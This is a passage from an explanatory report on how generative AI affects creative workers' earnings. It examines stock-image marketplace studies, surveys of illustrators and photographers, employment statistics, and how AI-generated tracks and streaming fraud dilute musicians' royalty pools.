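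Some sellers left before they had AI images to compete with, perhaps because they expected to lose sales or objected to the policy. In the 2025 version of the study, the number of people uploading human-made images fell by about 16% in the first six months after the announcement. That drop may overstate how many left. Goldberg and Lam counted the people who uploaded human-made images each month, so a photographer who switched entirely to AI, or who stopped uploading but still earned royalties on old pictures, would drop out of the count.

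The sales figures don't measure earnings either. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not how many times, so an image with 500 customers counted the same as an image with one. The number of human sellers and the number of their images that sold fell by almost the same percentage, so the remaining sellers averaged about as many sold images as sellers had before. But if the weaker sellers left first, those who stayed had previously sold more than the average, so they may still have lost income.

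A seller on this marketplace has the same problem as the illustrator on Pixiv. Suppose a journalist searches for "road rage", looks through 300 pictures and licenses an AI-generated one. Without it, she might have licensed any of the others or none. If she would have licensed a photographer's picture, that photographer never learns about her search.

### What buyers gained

Buyers seem to have benefited. Goldberg's estimates imply that for every 100 images that would have sold without the new policy, 182 sold with it, 72 human-made and 110 AI-generated. Therefore, 28 of the AI sales replaced sales of human-made images. The other 82, about three quarters, were additional sales for the marketplace, although some may have replaced purchases from other sites or commissions from illustrators.

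In the 2025 estimates, total sales also grew more where buyers had less choice, rising by about 63% for search terms with fewer pictures and by about 35% for those with more. Human sellers' sales fell by about 38% in the larger categories and 23% in the smaller ones, where AI images may have filled some gaps.

Goldberg also estimated that the quality of new images rose by 10% overall and by 2% among human-made images, probably because weaker sellers left. In an interview for Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025), he said of human artists, "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." He and Lam did not think their findings justified a ban on AI images.

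In the 2025 paper, "quality" meant a computer model's estimate of the chance that an image would have sold before AI arrived, so it measured commercial appeal more than artistic merit. Sales of human-made images became concentrated among fewer people, which Goldberg and Lam took as a sign that some of the sellers who left had held a significant share of the market.

The evidence that buyers gained variety is weaker. The 2025 paper reported that AI images made the selection more varied, but in the 2026 estimates they cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which Goldberg says may limit their value. Wei found that themes on Pixiv became less diverse as AI images arrived, and that the share of adult content and female characters grew. Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025) describes a study by Zhou and Lee in which the most novel work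 made with AI became more novel over time, while average novelty fell. A buyer looking for something unusual may therefore be better off, but would have to search through more similar pictures to find it.

Even if buyers gained more than human sellers lost, the sellers shared in the gain only if they started selling AI images themselves. The royalties on the 110 AI sales went to the people who uploaded those images.

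### When buyers make their own pictures

The number of AI images for sale has kept growing since these studies ended. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that the blogger Robert Kneschke counted 313 million AI images and 342 million others on the site in April 2025. Two years earlier, he had counted 8.5 million AI images, or 2.5% of the total. By his figures, the rest of the collection grew by only around 10 million in that time. Adobe disputes his percentage. Photographers told Kneschke that the site was rejecting far more of their pictures as too similar to existing ones, and in May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits.

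The marketplaces may now be losing customers too. *Adobe's AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business* (Schonauer, 2026) relays a report that Adobe's image generator, Firefly, was taking business from Adobe Stock faster than predicted. Pieter12, who posted part of the report on a photography forum, quoted Adobe president David Wadhwani as saying the traditional stock business had declined more steeply than the company expected.

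Goldberg and Lam thought that customers making their own pictures with AI would probably not matter much on the marketplace they studied, because its customers wanted images from a reputable source with clear copyright. If more of them do make their own, human sellers will lose sales that researchers cannot trace to AI by studying marketplace listings, because the competing images are never listed for sale.

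## What surveys of artists and national job figures show

Surveys of creators can pick up losses that studies of job platforms and marketplaces miss. When an art editor makes a picture with AI instead of commissioning one, no platform records the lost commission, but the illustrator who usually draws for her may notice. Several surveys have found losses so widespread that one would expect them to show up in national figures for jobs and pay. Economists who examined those figures found that the creative industries employ far fewer people than they did four years ago, but they found little sign that AI has lowered artists' average earnings.

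### Illustrators

In 2026, 549 illustrators answered *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body. Of these, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, compared with 32% in 2025, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. The share rose by 14 percentage points, or more than 40%, not by 14% as Corrêa de Brito (2026) wrote in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*.

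The 46% figure covers illustrators who have ever lost work this way, so in an unchanging group it could only rise, even if clients were switching to AI more slowly than before. If the same people had answered in both years, about one in five of those who had not yet lost work (14 of every 68) would have lost some for the first time. But the respondents may have been quite different people, since the 2026 report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000, about nine times as many. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26% of illustrators had lost work in an earlier survey, from January 2024, by another British body, the Society of Authors. The three figures rise as one would expect if displacement were growing, but nobody has followed the same illustrators from one survey to the next.

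The mix of people who reply also affects the result. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure was 46%, so the first group must have made up about 42% of the sample. If that group makes up only 20% of the profession, and the two rates are right, about 41% of all illustrators would have lost work to AI.

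Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the previous 12 months, 40% at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. More than half of all respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in that time, and 22% of those said it had fallen by over half. Commissions lost to AI cannot explain all of these falls, because fewer people reported ever losing such a commission than reported a lower income. The Association warned against blaming AI for everything and pointed to a weak economy and years of pressure on creative budgets.

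Illustrators have first-hand evidence about the work they still get, though they often have to guess why a commission never came. In the survey, 62% had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, and 36% said clients had asked them to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image. In addition, 31% had faced pressure to lower their fees, and 27% said clients had asked for faster delivery. A count of jobs would not show these changes, because an illustrator who redraws a generated picture for a lower fee still has a job.

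### Photographers

About 600 of the roughly 3,000 members of the Association of Photographers, another British trade body, answered its January 2026 survey. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that 58% of respondents had lost commissioned work to AI. That share was the same as a year earlier, but PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* adds that the average reported loss had risen from about £14,400 to £34,900.

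The average loss seems to be based on very few photographers. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million" but converts it to $1.4 million, so the correct figure must be about £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss of £34,900 gives 29 photographers, out of roughly 350 who said they had lost work. In a group that small, one lost £300,000 contract would add more than £10,000 to the average. The typical loss may therefore have risen much less than 142%, or not at all.

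The same respondents reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year. If the 600 had earned an average of £40,000 each the year before, their total income would have risen from £24 million to £26.4 million. Without the £1 million of reported losses, it would have reached about £27.4 million, a rise of 14%. On these assumptions, AI reduced the group's income growth by about four percentage points. But if all 350 had lost £34,900 each, the losses would total about £12 million, half of what the whole group had earned the year before. It is hard to see how incomes could have risen after losses that large, so the average almost certainly does not describe most of the photographers who lost work.

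Members can lose commissions while their income rises because the first question counts only lost work, while income includes whatever replaced it. A photographer who loses a £5,000 catalogue job to an image generator and then finds £6,000 of wedding work has lost a commission to AI and is £1,000 better off. She may still have suffered a loss, since without the generator she might have had both jobs, or might have turned down the weddings. The survey also found that members had licensed 65% fewer commissioned images. Some may have moved to fewer, better-paid jobs, or to other kinds of work.

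Photographers who quit and stopped paying their subscription would not have received a members' survey. If many of them had low incomes, their departure would raise the average income of members even if nobody earned more.

### Novelists and other artists

Most novelists do not live on their novels alone, and AI may hurt them first by taking the other work that pays for their writing. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes Clementine Collett's 2025 survey of 258 published novelists and 74 people who work in publishing, such as editors and agents. Of the novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example because they had lost other work that supported their fiction. This is consistent with evidence from online job platforms, where demand for short commercial writing fell sharply.

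The survey's most quoted findings are forecasts. Just over half of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to lower their future income. Two-thirds of all those surveyed considered romance authors "extremely threatened". These answers show how worried novelists are, and people in the trade may well foresee losses before they appear in the statistics. But at least 46% of the novelists expected to lose income without reporting any loss so far.

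The wording of a question can change the result a great deal. Among the visual artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues, 90% reported fewer opportunities for income, but 54% reported a lower income. Three-quarters said AI had made their jobs or their supply of clients less secure. An artist could truthfully report fewer opportunities and less security in a year when she earned as much as before, if she had to work harder to find clients.

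The Freelance League of Japan polled nearly 25,000 creatives, and about 12% reported lost income, compared with 54% in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. The surveys covered different professions and recruited people in different ways, so the gap does not show that AI has done four times as much damage to artists in the West. The Japanese sample is more than 60 times as large, but a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the respondents were unlike other people in their professions, the result would still be wrong.

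### Who answers the surveys

The Association of Illustrators published an open link to its survey and asked people to share it with illustrators, agents, educators, graduates and creative networks. Nobody knows how many illustrators saw it, so the response rate can't be calculated. The invitation welcomed replies from people "whether AI has affected your practice directly, indirectly, or not at all". It also began by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and other effects of AI, and said the results would support campaigning and talks with the government.

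Such an invitation is likely to attract people who have lost work, and a difference in willingness to reply can greatly distort the result. Suppose a country has 5,000 illustrators, of whom 500 have lost work to AI. If 30% of those who have lost work fill in the survey and 4% of the others do, the organisers receive 150 replies from illustrators who have lost work and 180 from the rest. They would report that 45% of illustrators had lost work, when the true figure was 10%.

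The photographers' survey allows a firmer calculation, because its organisers know how many members they have. About 350 members said they had lost work. The true share of the membership could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 2,400 who did not reply had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range. The Society of Authors had an even lower response rate, at most about 6%. It received nearly 800 replies after inviting its 12,500 members and other authors, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024).

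Selection could also work the other way. Illustrators who have left the profession are less likely to see the survey link, and busy ones may have no time to reply. On balance, though, the published percentages are probably too high for the professions as a whole. Headlines tend to omit that the figures describe only respondents, as in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

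Jiang and colleagues screened participants more carefully. They recruited 35 people at a convention for professional artists and through artists they trusted. They recruited the other 343 through social media and sent them personal survey links only after seeing evidence of their work, such as a portfolio. These checks keep out people who only claim to be artists, but they cannot make the sample representative. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% strongly, and 85% never used it at work. By contrast, a third of the novelists in the Cambridge survey used AI in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking things up. Visual artists may dislike AI more than novelists do, but those who dislike it most also had the most reason to respond.

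The organisations have openly used their surveys to lobby. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a joint report in which five British creators' bodies, including the two associations, urged the government to protect creators' rights. Lobbying is normal for a trade body and does not make the answers false. The surveys are good evidence that many British illustrators and photographers have lost commissions to AI, and that some have lost thousands of pounds, but they do not reliably show what share of the profession has lost work this way.

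### Two hundred thousand missing jobs

National employment figures avoid this problem because statistical agencies choose whom to ask and work hard to get replies. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), Politano, an economist who writes a newsletter, used such figures to count jobs in American creative industries, including film, publishing, broadcasting and graphic design. These industries lost more than 200,000 jobs over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Politano found similarly deep and long losses only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and this time there was no general recession.

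More than 100,000 of the jobs were in film and television, which lost nearly a third of its workforce. Written publishing lost more than 70,000. The decline began around the time ChatGPT appeared, and some news outlets blamed AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported Politano's count under a headline that goes well beyond what the count shows. Gil (2026), in *Creative Jobs Have Plummeted Amid the AI Boom*, noted that Politano does not blame AI for all the losses.

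Politano names several other causes. Hollywood companies have merged, producers have moved filming abroad, and audiences have turned from television to people who post videos on social media. Newspapers and magazines were cutting staff decades before generative AI existed. Media companies have reasons to hide their use of AI, because the public dislikes it and because it could weaken their copyright in what they produce. Outsiders therefore cannot simply compare companies that use AI with those that don't.

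Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. This is a rough difference-in-differences comparison, with live entertainment as the less affected group, and it helps rule out a general loss of interest in culture. But two other factors would produce the same gap without any AI. Theatres and concert venues may have been growing partly because they were still recovering from the pandemic, and social media competes far more directly with television than with concerts.

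Official job counts also leave out many of the people who answer artists' surveys. Politano's figures cover everyone on the payroll of a company in a creative industry, whatever they do there, and omit people who work for themselves. Other statistics sort people by occupation, and household surveys, which question people at home, include the self-employed. A person's place in each depends on how they earn their living:

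| Person | Payroll jobs in creative industries | Payroll jobs in artistic occupations | Artists in household surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant at a film studio | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Staff illustrator at a toy company | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Freelance illustrator | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Teacher who illustrates at weekends | Not counted | Not counted | Usually counted as a teacher |

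Politano's count could greatly overstate the number of artists that AI has put out of work and still leave out most of the displacement that illustrators describe. When a studio closes, its accountants, electricians and drivers add to the losses in the creative industries, even if AI could do none of their jobs. But the count covers only payroll jobs, so it does not change when a magazine stops commissioning ten freelance illustrators.

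### Earnings in exposed occupations

A better test is whether artists did worse in the occupations that AI can help with most. Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, ran this test on US data from 2017 to 2024. In simplified form, the method is the regression that Demirci and colleagues ran on job posts, with earnings in place of posts. Makridis gave each occupation a score for its exposure to language models instead of sorting occupations into affected and unaffected groups. β is roughly the extra change in pay after ChatGPT's release in a fully exposed occupation, compared with one that is not exposed at all. If β were −0.1, earnings in an occupation where a language model can help with 60% of the tasks would fall by about 4% relative to one where it can help with 20%.

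In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis reports that the estimates for earnings were generally close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. The employment results were less clear. In some versions of the analysis, jobs appeared to have grown more slowly in the exposed occupations, but in others they did not, and the uncertainty was large. Makridis's university announced the study in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), whose subtitle, "Jobs stayed, tasks changed", is firmer than the employment results justify.

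The omission of freelancers is a weaker explanation for this result than for the payroll counts. Makridis used payroll data for wages and jobs, but also used the American Community Survey, a large household survey that includes self-employed people. If freelance artists' earnings in exposed occupations had collapsed by 2024, the drop should have appeared in that survey.

The exposure score is a more serious limitation because it measures only what language models can do. An illustrator's main task is drawing, so illustration may get a low score even though image generators can replace an illustrator's work. Any losses among illustrators would then make writers' losses look smaller by comparison, as in the platform study by Teutloff and colleagues. The study is therefore much more informative about artistic work that involves text. The method also cannot detect a loss that affects all artists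 equally, since β would be zero if AI cut every artist's earnings by 5%.

Hours changed more clearly than earnings. Makridis suggests that artists may be working more intensively, with more drafts and more coordination, without earning more. An artist who works 42 hours a week instead of 40 for the same pay earns nearly 5% less per hour, but her annual earnings look unchanged. The study also found that artists mostly use generative AI for early-stage work such as finding ideas and drafting, which is consistent with AI changing their jobs more than replacing them. But this finding is unlikely to cover artists who have lost their work altogether, since they have no current work in which to use AI.

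The data also end too early to settle the question. The Association of Illustrators' figure rose by 14 points after the start of 2025, and image generators have improved greatly since 2024. Makridis writes that the findings are no reassurance about displacement, and that effects may appear in hiring, contracts and bargaining before they appear in pay.

In the illustrators' survey, 46% of respondents had lost work, and those who could give a figure reported losing an average of at least £3,400. If the respondents were typical and all of the 46% had lost that much in the past year, the average loss across all illustrators would be nearly £1,600. For an illustrator who earns £20,000 a year, that is 8%, before counting any work she found instead. If the true share who had lost work were half as large, and they replaced half of the lost income, the average fall would be 2%. Researchers would struggle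 to tell a 2% fall from ordinary variation, although some illustrators would have lost over £10,000.

### California

California has lost creative jobs faster than most places and is home to many AI companies. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) found that the state's creative economy lost about 114,000 jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. Jobs in film, television and sound fell by about 30%. Otis, an art college in Los Angeles, concluded that AI was not responsible.

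Its best evidence is that the quarter of creative jobs most exposed to AI grew faster than jobs in the rest of the state's economy, on three measures of exposure. Writers and artists gained jobs after ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, whose work is harder to automate, lost them. If AI were the main cause of job losses, one would expect the reverse. But job growth doesn't measure fees, or whether freelancers who still have work get fewer commissions than before.

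The college also divided the change in jobs into three parts. Suppose a state has 1,000 film jobs. Nationwide, total employment grows by 4% and film employment falls by 6%, while the state's film employment falls by 12%. The state would have gained 40 film jobs if film had kept pace with the national economy. It lost 100 because film did ten percentage points worse than the economy nationwide, and another 60 because the state's film industry did worse than the national one, for a net loss of 120. In California, about half of the actual loss came from national trends in the creative industries. The other half, 57,000 jobs, was specific to the state, where housing and other costs are unusually high.

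Otis found that the local losses were not concentrated in the sectors most exposed to AI, so California's companies do not seem to have lost more jobs by adopting AI faster. But if studios across the country had replaced staff with AI, those losses would be counted in the industry half, and this method cannot be used to identify their cause. Otis plausibly attributes much of that half to streaming companies, which spent heavily on new programmes to compete for subscribers, lost a great deal of money and then cut their budgets. Film workers would have lost jobs through those cuts with or without AI.

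In interviews with more than 20 creative professionals, nobody said AI had replaced a whole role. Several said supervisors expected more from them because of AI, and checking its output used up much of the time it saved. This fits Makridis's finding about hours. However, the people interviewed still had creative careers, and many workers told Otis they hid their use of AI for fear of being replaced.

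Similarly, Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose over six months, and described the change as redistribution, not replacement. Adobe sells an image generator, and hiring varies with the seasons, so a six-month rise is weak evidence. Job advertisements also rarely cover one-off commissions such as book covers or magazine illustrations.

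### Beginners

An average can also stay level while people at the start of their careers do badly. Suppose a design company employs 90 experienced designers at £40,000 and ten juniors at £22,000, an average of £38,200. It starts using AI for the juniors' work and lets four of them go. Total employment falls by only 4%, and average pay rises to £38,875, although nobody is paid more and 40% of the juniors have lost their jobs.

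Something similar may be happening in the wider economy. Columbia SIPA (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dominski and Lee, which found that higher exposure to AI was associated with lower employment in the United States, particularly among younger and college-educated workers. The study covers all kinds of work, so it cannot show whether young artists are doing worse than other young people.

British advertising is a closer example. The number of agency staff aged 25 or under fell by 19% in a year, from 3,632 to 2,936, according to industry figures reported by Winsome Marketing. Staff at creative agencies fell by about 14% over the same period. Winsome attributes the loss of young staff to AI, which can do many entry-level tasks, but gives no evidence that distinguishes the effect of AI from that of a general cut in hiring. Nearly 60% of those who left agencies had resigned.

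Companies can also reduce their junior staff by leaving vacancies unfilled. A graduate who never gets a first job has no lost salary or cancelled commission to report, and she may never join a trade body that could survey her.

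## Musicians and the shared royalty pool of streaming services

Musicians can lose income to AI without losing jobs, commissions or listeners, because of how most music streaming services pay. Under a pro rata royalty pool, the service divides part of its subscription and advertising income among rights holders by their share of all streams. When AI-generated tracks account for some of those streams, less money is left for everyone else.

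### Dividing €10 million

Suppose a service has €10 million to divide for the year, and its users play tracks one billion times. Each stream is worth one cent, so a musician with one million streams earns €10,000. AI-generated tracks then rise to make up 5% of all streams.

If people play the AI tracks on top of their usual listening, perhaps while they sleep, the total rises to about 1,053 million streams. The musician still has her million, but each is now worth 0.95 cents, so she earns €9,500. If the AI tracks instead replace human music evenly, the total stays at one billion and each stream still pays one cent. She now has only 950,000 streams, and again earns €9,500. The result is the same because her income depends only on shares:

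income = pool × human music's share of all streams × her share of the streams of human music

In both cases this is €10 million × 0.95 × 0.001.

The musician loses the same amount whether or not the AI tracks copy anything and whatever they sound like, even if she sings folk songs and they are sounds of rain. Like the illustrators on Pixiv, she has no identifiable rival. If 50,000 AI tracks share the 50 million streams evenly, removing one of them would earn her about one cent more.

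AI tracks are unlikely to replace human music evenly. If all 50 million AI streams replaced relaxing piano music, which previously had 200 million streams, a pianist with a million streams would lose €2,500 and the folk singer would lose nothing. Record companies, publishers and distributors usually receive the money first, so they share the loss. If a singer's contract gives her 20% of the royalties, she would lose €100 of the €500 and the companies would lose the rest.

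New subscribers can hide the loss. According to *Global Music Report 2026* (Szczepanski, 2026), recorded-music revenue grew by 6.4% in 2025, to $31.7 billion, and paid streaming reached 837 million subscribers. If the pool and the listening in the example both grew by 6%, and the new subscribers had the same tastes as the old ones, the musician would earn €10,070 with the AI tracks and €10,600 without them. Her royalty statement would show a small rise, although AI had cost her €530. She would lose nothing if the AI tracks themselves attracted enough subscribers to add about €526,000 to the original pool.

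A minimum-stream rule would also change the result. Since 2024, Spotify has paid no royalties on recordings with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. Suppose such a rule disqualifies 40 million of the 50 million AI streams, along with 10 million streams of little-known human musicians. The service then divides the €10 million over 950 million streams, and a musician with 950,000 of them earns €10,000 again. However, €100,000 of the money the rule redistributes would otherwise have gone to other human musicians. People who use bots to play their own AI tracks can avoid the rule by concentrating the plays on fewer tracks.

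| Case | Pool | Streams that count | Musician's streams | Musician's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | €10 million | 1,000 million | 1,000,000 | €10,000 |
| AI streams added to human listening | €10 million | 1,053 million | 1,000,000 | €9,500 |
| AI streams replace human listening evenly | €10 million | 1,000 million | 950,000 | €9,500 |
| Even replacement, with 6% more money and listening | €10.6 million | 1,060 million | 1,007,000 | €10,070 |
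| Even replacement, with a minimum-stream rule | €10 million | 950 million | 950,000 | €10,000 |

### Many uploads, few plays

The most detailed figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated music. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks, a level Deezer first announced in July (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). But they account for only 1 to 3% of streams.

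The gap arises partly because the first percentage covers only new tracks, while the second covers everything people play, including decades of older songs. AI's share of listening to new music may therefore be higher than 3%. Still, anyone going by the upload figure alone would greatly overestimate how much money AI tracks take from the pool.

Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. A typical fraudster uploads large numbers of tracks, has bots play them, and collects the royalties. AI generators make this cheaper because the fraudster doesn't need musicians. They also make it harder to detect, because the fraudster can spread the plays over thousands of tracks so that none looks suspiciously popular.

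Deezer does not pay for streams that it identifies as fraudulent. With AI tracks at 3% of the streams in the example, the musician would lose €300 if the service paid for all of them, but only about €46 if it caught the 85% that were fake. The fake plays would also cause a different kind of loss, since they would come from someone using a generator to take money from the pool, not from listeners choosing AI music over hers.

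Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how many AI tracks are uploaded. That makes its low figure for AI music's share of listening more believable, though the figure would be too low if the software missed many tracks. The figure also leaves out songs that people made with some help from AI. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a figure for music that "used AI" in July 2026, which is a broader category than "fully AI-generated", and the figure covers releases, not listening.

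Less information is available about other services. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* reports that Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025. In September 2025, Spotify gave the same number for "spammy" tracks it had removed over 12 months, so humans may have made some of them. Neither account includes how often people played the tracks.

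Deezer also looked at the music collections that new subscribers brought from other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. This is good evidence that AI music reaches real listeners on other services, often without their knowledge. But one track in a collection of 500 is only 0.2% of it, so AI music could still have a very small share of listening.

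### What the services have changed

Deezer began labelling AI-generated music in June 2025. It also keeps these tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. This probably lowers their share of streams, since many people let the service choose what plays next. The share may be higher than Deezer's 1 to 3% on services that still recommend such tracks.

In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. But a label protects musicians' income only if listeners act on it. About 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, while 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to offer a switch that removes AI tracks and artists from a user's search results.

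In July, Deezer said it would delete fully AI-generated tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deleting unplayed tracks does not increase musicians' royalties, because a track with no streams takes no money from the pool. Deleting the tracks used for fraud helps musicians only if Deezer would otherwise have missed some of their future fake plays.

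None of these measures stops AI tracks from earning royalties when real people play them. Deezer has said that removing all AI music, or refusing to pay for it, would need careful consideration. A service that refused to pay would also have to decide how much human work a song needs to count as human-made, and an error could cost a musician all her income from that song on the service.

### The forecast of a 24% loss

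The most widely repeated estimate of musicians' losses is much larger than Deezer's listening figures would suggest. CISAC, an international confederation of the collecting societies that gather royalties for songwriters, composers and other authors, announced in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. Complete Music Update pointed out that "music creators" here means songwriters, so any losses to recording artists would be additional.

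The forecast comes from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024), which the consulting firm PMP Strategy produced for CISAC. The study divides collecting societies' income into categories such as digital services, broadcasting, and live and background music. It projects each category to 2028 from past growth, as if generative AI did not exist, and then estimates the share that the societies would lose to AI. That share is 30% for digital services and about 22% for broadcasting and for live and background music. The estimated losses total €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years.

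The reasoning in the €10 million pool example also applies to streaming. Songwriters received about 8.2% of streaming revenue in 2023. If human music earns 80% of streaming revenue in 2028 instead of nearly all of it, their share falls to about 6.6%, close to the forecast 6.4%. PMP Strategy expected AI music to add about €1.4 billion to streaming revenue in 2028, but to take about €10 billion that would otherwise have gone to human music.

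The percentages are the weak point because nobody had measured a loss. PMP Strategy based them on workshops and about 50 interviews in 2024 with people from collecting societies, publishers, streaming services and technology companies, among others. If the experts had settled on 15% for digital services, the predicted digital loss would have been half as large.

The sponsor, CISAC, also wanted a particular result. It writes that it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies", and it used the findings to call for stronger protection of creators. PMP Strategy describes its view as independent and says it doesn't guarantee the conclusions. But the collecting societies that helped choose and check the assumptions stood to gain from a high estimate.

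The 24% is the difference between songwriters' projected income in 2028 with generative AI and without it. Many readers have also mistaken it for a fall of a quarter from current income. If €4 billion is 24% of the income expected without AI, songwriters would still receive between €12 billion and €13 billion in 2028. CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025) puts music royalties at €12.59 billion in 2024. PMP Strategy was therefore predicting that songwriters' income would barely grow for several years, which would still be a serious loss after inflation.

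UNESCO, the United Nations agency for culture, gave the same figures as CISAC in a February 2026 report, 24% for music and 21% for film and television by 2028. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) reported that music creators "could see their revenues fall by 24 per cent". Since the percentages and the year match, UNESCO was almost certainly repeating CISAC's forecast, and its report does not make the forecast more reliable.

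An earlier forecast for GEMA and SACEM, the German and French music collecting societies, similarly put 27% of music creators' income at risk by 2028, or €950 million in that year. But collecting societies paid for this study too, and it also relied on expert interviews. The researchers surveyed 14,795 of the societies' members, and 71% feared that musicians might no longer be able to make a living from their work.

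### Evidence since the forecast

In a study, PMP Strategy forecast that AI music would replace about 5% of human music's streaming revenue in 2025, rising to 18% of the whole market in 2028. On Deezer, AI tracks had at most 3% of streams in 2026. If 85% of those streams were fraudulent and unpaid, as in the highest estimate for 2025, AI tracks had less than half a percent of paid streams. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it, but its own figures are well below the forecast.

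Deezer is only one service, however, and it hides AI tracks from its recommendations. PMP Strategy also thought streaming companies might generate their own music for studying or running playlists, because they would owe less in royalties. If a large service did this, AI's share of listening could rise quickly.

Royalty collections have not fallen sharply either. Collecting societies took in a record €15.5 billion for all the arts in 2025, 11.3% more than the year before, according to *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026). About 52% of the increase came from counting one American organisation, The Mechanical Licensing Collective, for the first time. Without it, collections grew by about 5.4%, compared with more than 6% in 2024 and more than 7% in 2023.

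This slowdown may not be an effect of AI, because it doesn't appear in digital music collections, where PMP Strategy expected the largest loss. Those collections rose by 27.9%, to €6.57 billion. The new member collects royalties from digital services, but even if its whole contribution belongs in that category, the rest grew by about 12%, compared with 10.8% growth in 2024.

These totals cannot show what songwriters would have earned without AI, and royalties often arrive months after people listen. So far, the forecast for streaming looks too high. It could still prove right for 2028 if AI's share of paid listening grows much faster than it has.

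### Music for adverts, games and films

Generative AI may first displace musicians who make music that companies buy to accompany something else. A company that needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar for an advert can commission a composer or license a ready-made track from a music library. Either way, the audience did not choose the music.

Generated music may already be good enough for many such uses, because a company that wants background music needs only a track that nobody notices. In a test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. The choice of songs probably misled people, since only 3% got all three right, while about 12% would have done so by tossing a coin for each song.

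PMP Strategy expected AI-generated music to account for about 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028, three times its expected share on ordinary streaming services. Library music resembles stock photography, where human sellers lost sales after one marketplace admitted AI images. But the 60% figure, like the rest of the forecast, is based on interviews and workshops, not sales data.

The consultants thought low-budget films, programmes and games would switch to generated music first, while expensive productions would keep hiring well-known composers. Game studios could also use AI to produce music that changes continuously with what each player does. Some of this music would be new, since no studio would pay a composer to write a separate score for every player, but it could also replace the main theme and background music the studio would otherwise have commissioned.

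The 24% forecast leaves out much of what composers could lose in this way. Suppose a composer would have earned €3,000 for writing the music for an advert and €500 in royalties when it was broadcast. If the advertising agency generates the music instead, she loses €3,500. PMP Strategy counted only money that passes through collecting societies, so its estimate for music would include only the €500. The forecast could therefore be too low for composers who live on commissions, even though it has so far been too high for streaming.

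The newest royalty figures contain little information about them for the same reason. Collections from television and radio fell by about 3% in 2025, to €3.31 billion. Cheaper generated background music could have caused the fall, but so could the move of audiences and advertising to the internet. Collections from live and background music rose by 7.7%, but that category combines concerts with music played in shops, so a rise in concert royalties could hide a fall in royalties from shops.

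### What licensing deals pay musicians

Record companies have begun to license music to firms they had sued for training on it without permission. In October 2025, Universal Music Group settled with Udio, which makes a song generator, and the two agreed to build a licensed service. In November, Warner Music Group reached a deal with Suno, Udio's main competitor. The companies promised artists a say in how AI would use their voices and songs, but did not publish how much individual musicians would earn.

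AI licensing fees may never reach the people who made the music. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, explains that licences under the European Union's rules on data mining pay the rights holders, who are not necessarily the authors. The rights holder is often a publisher or record company, and the musician's share depends on her contract. PMP Strategy described an early case in 2024, in which the developer of the music generator Jen had trained it on licensed catalogues but had no licence with the organisations that represent creators.

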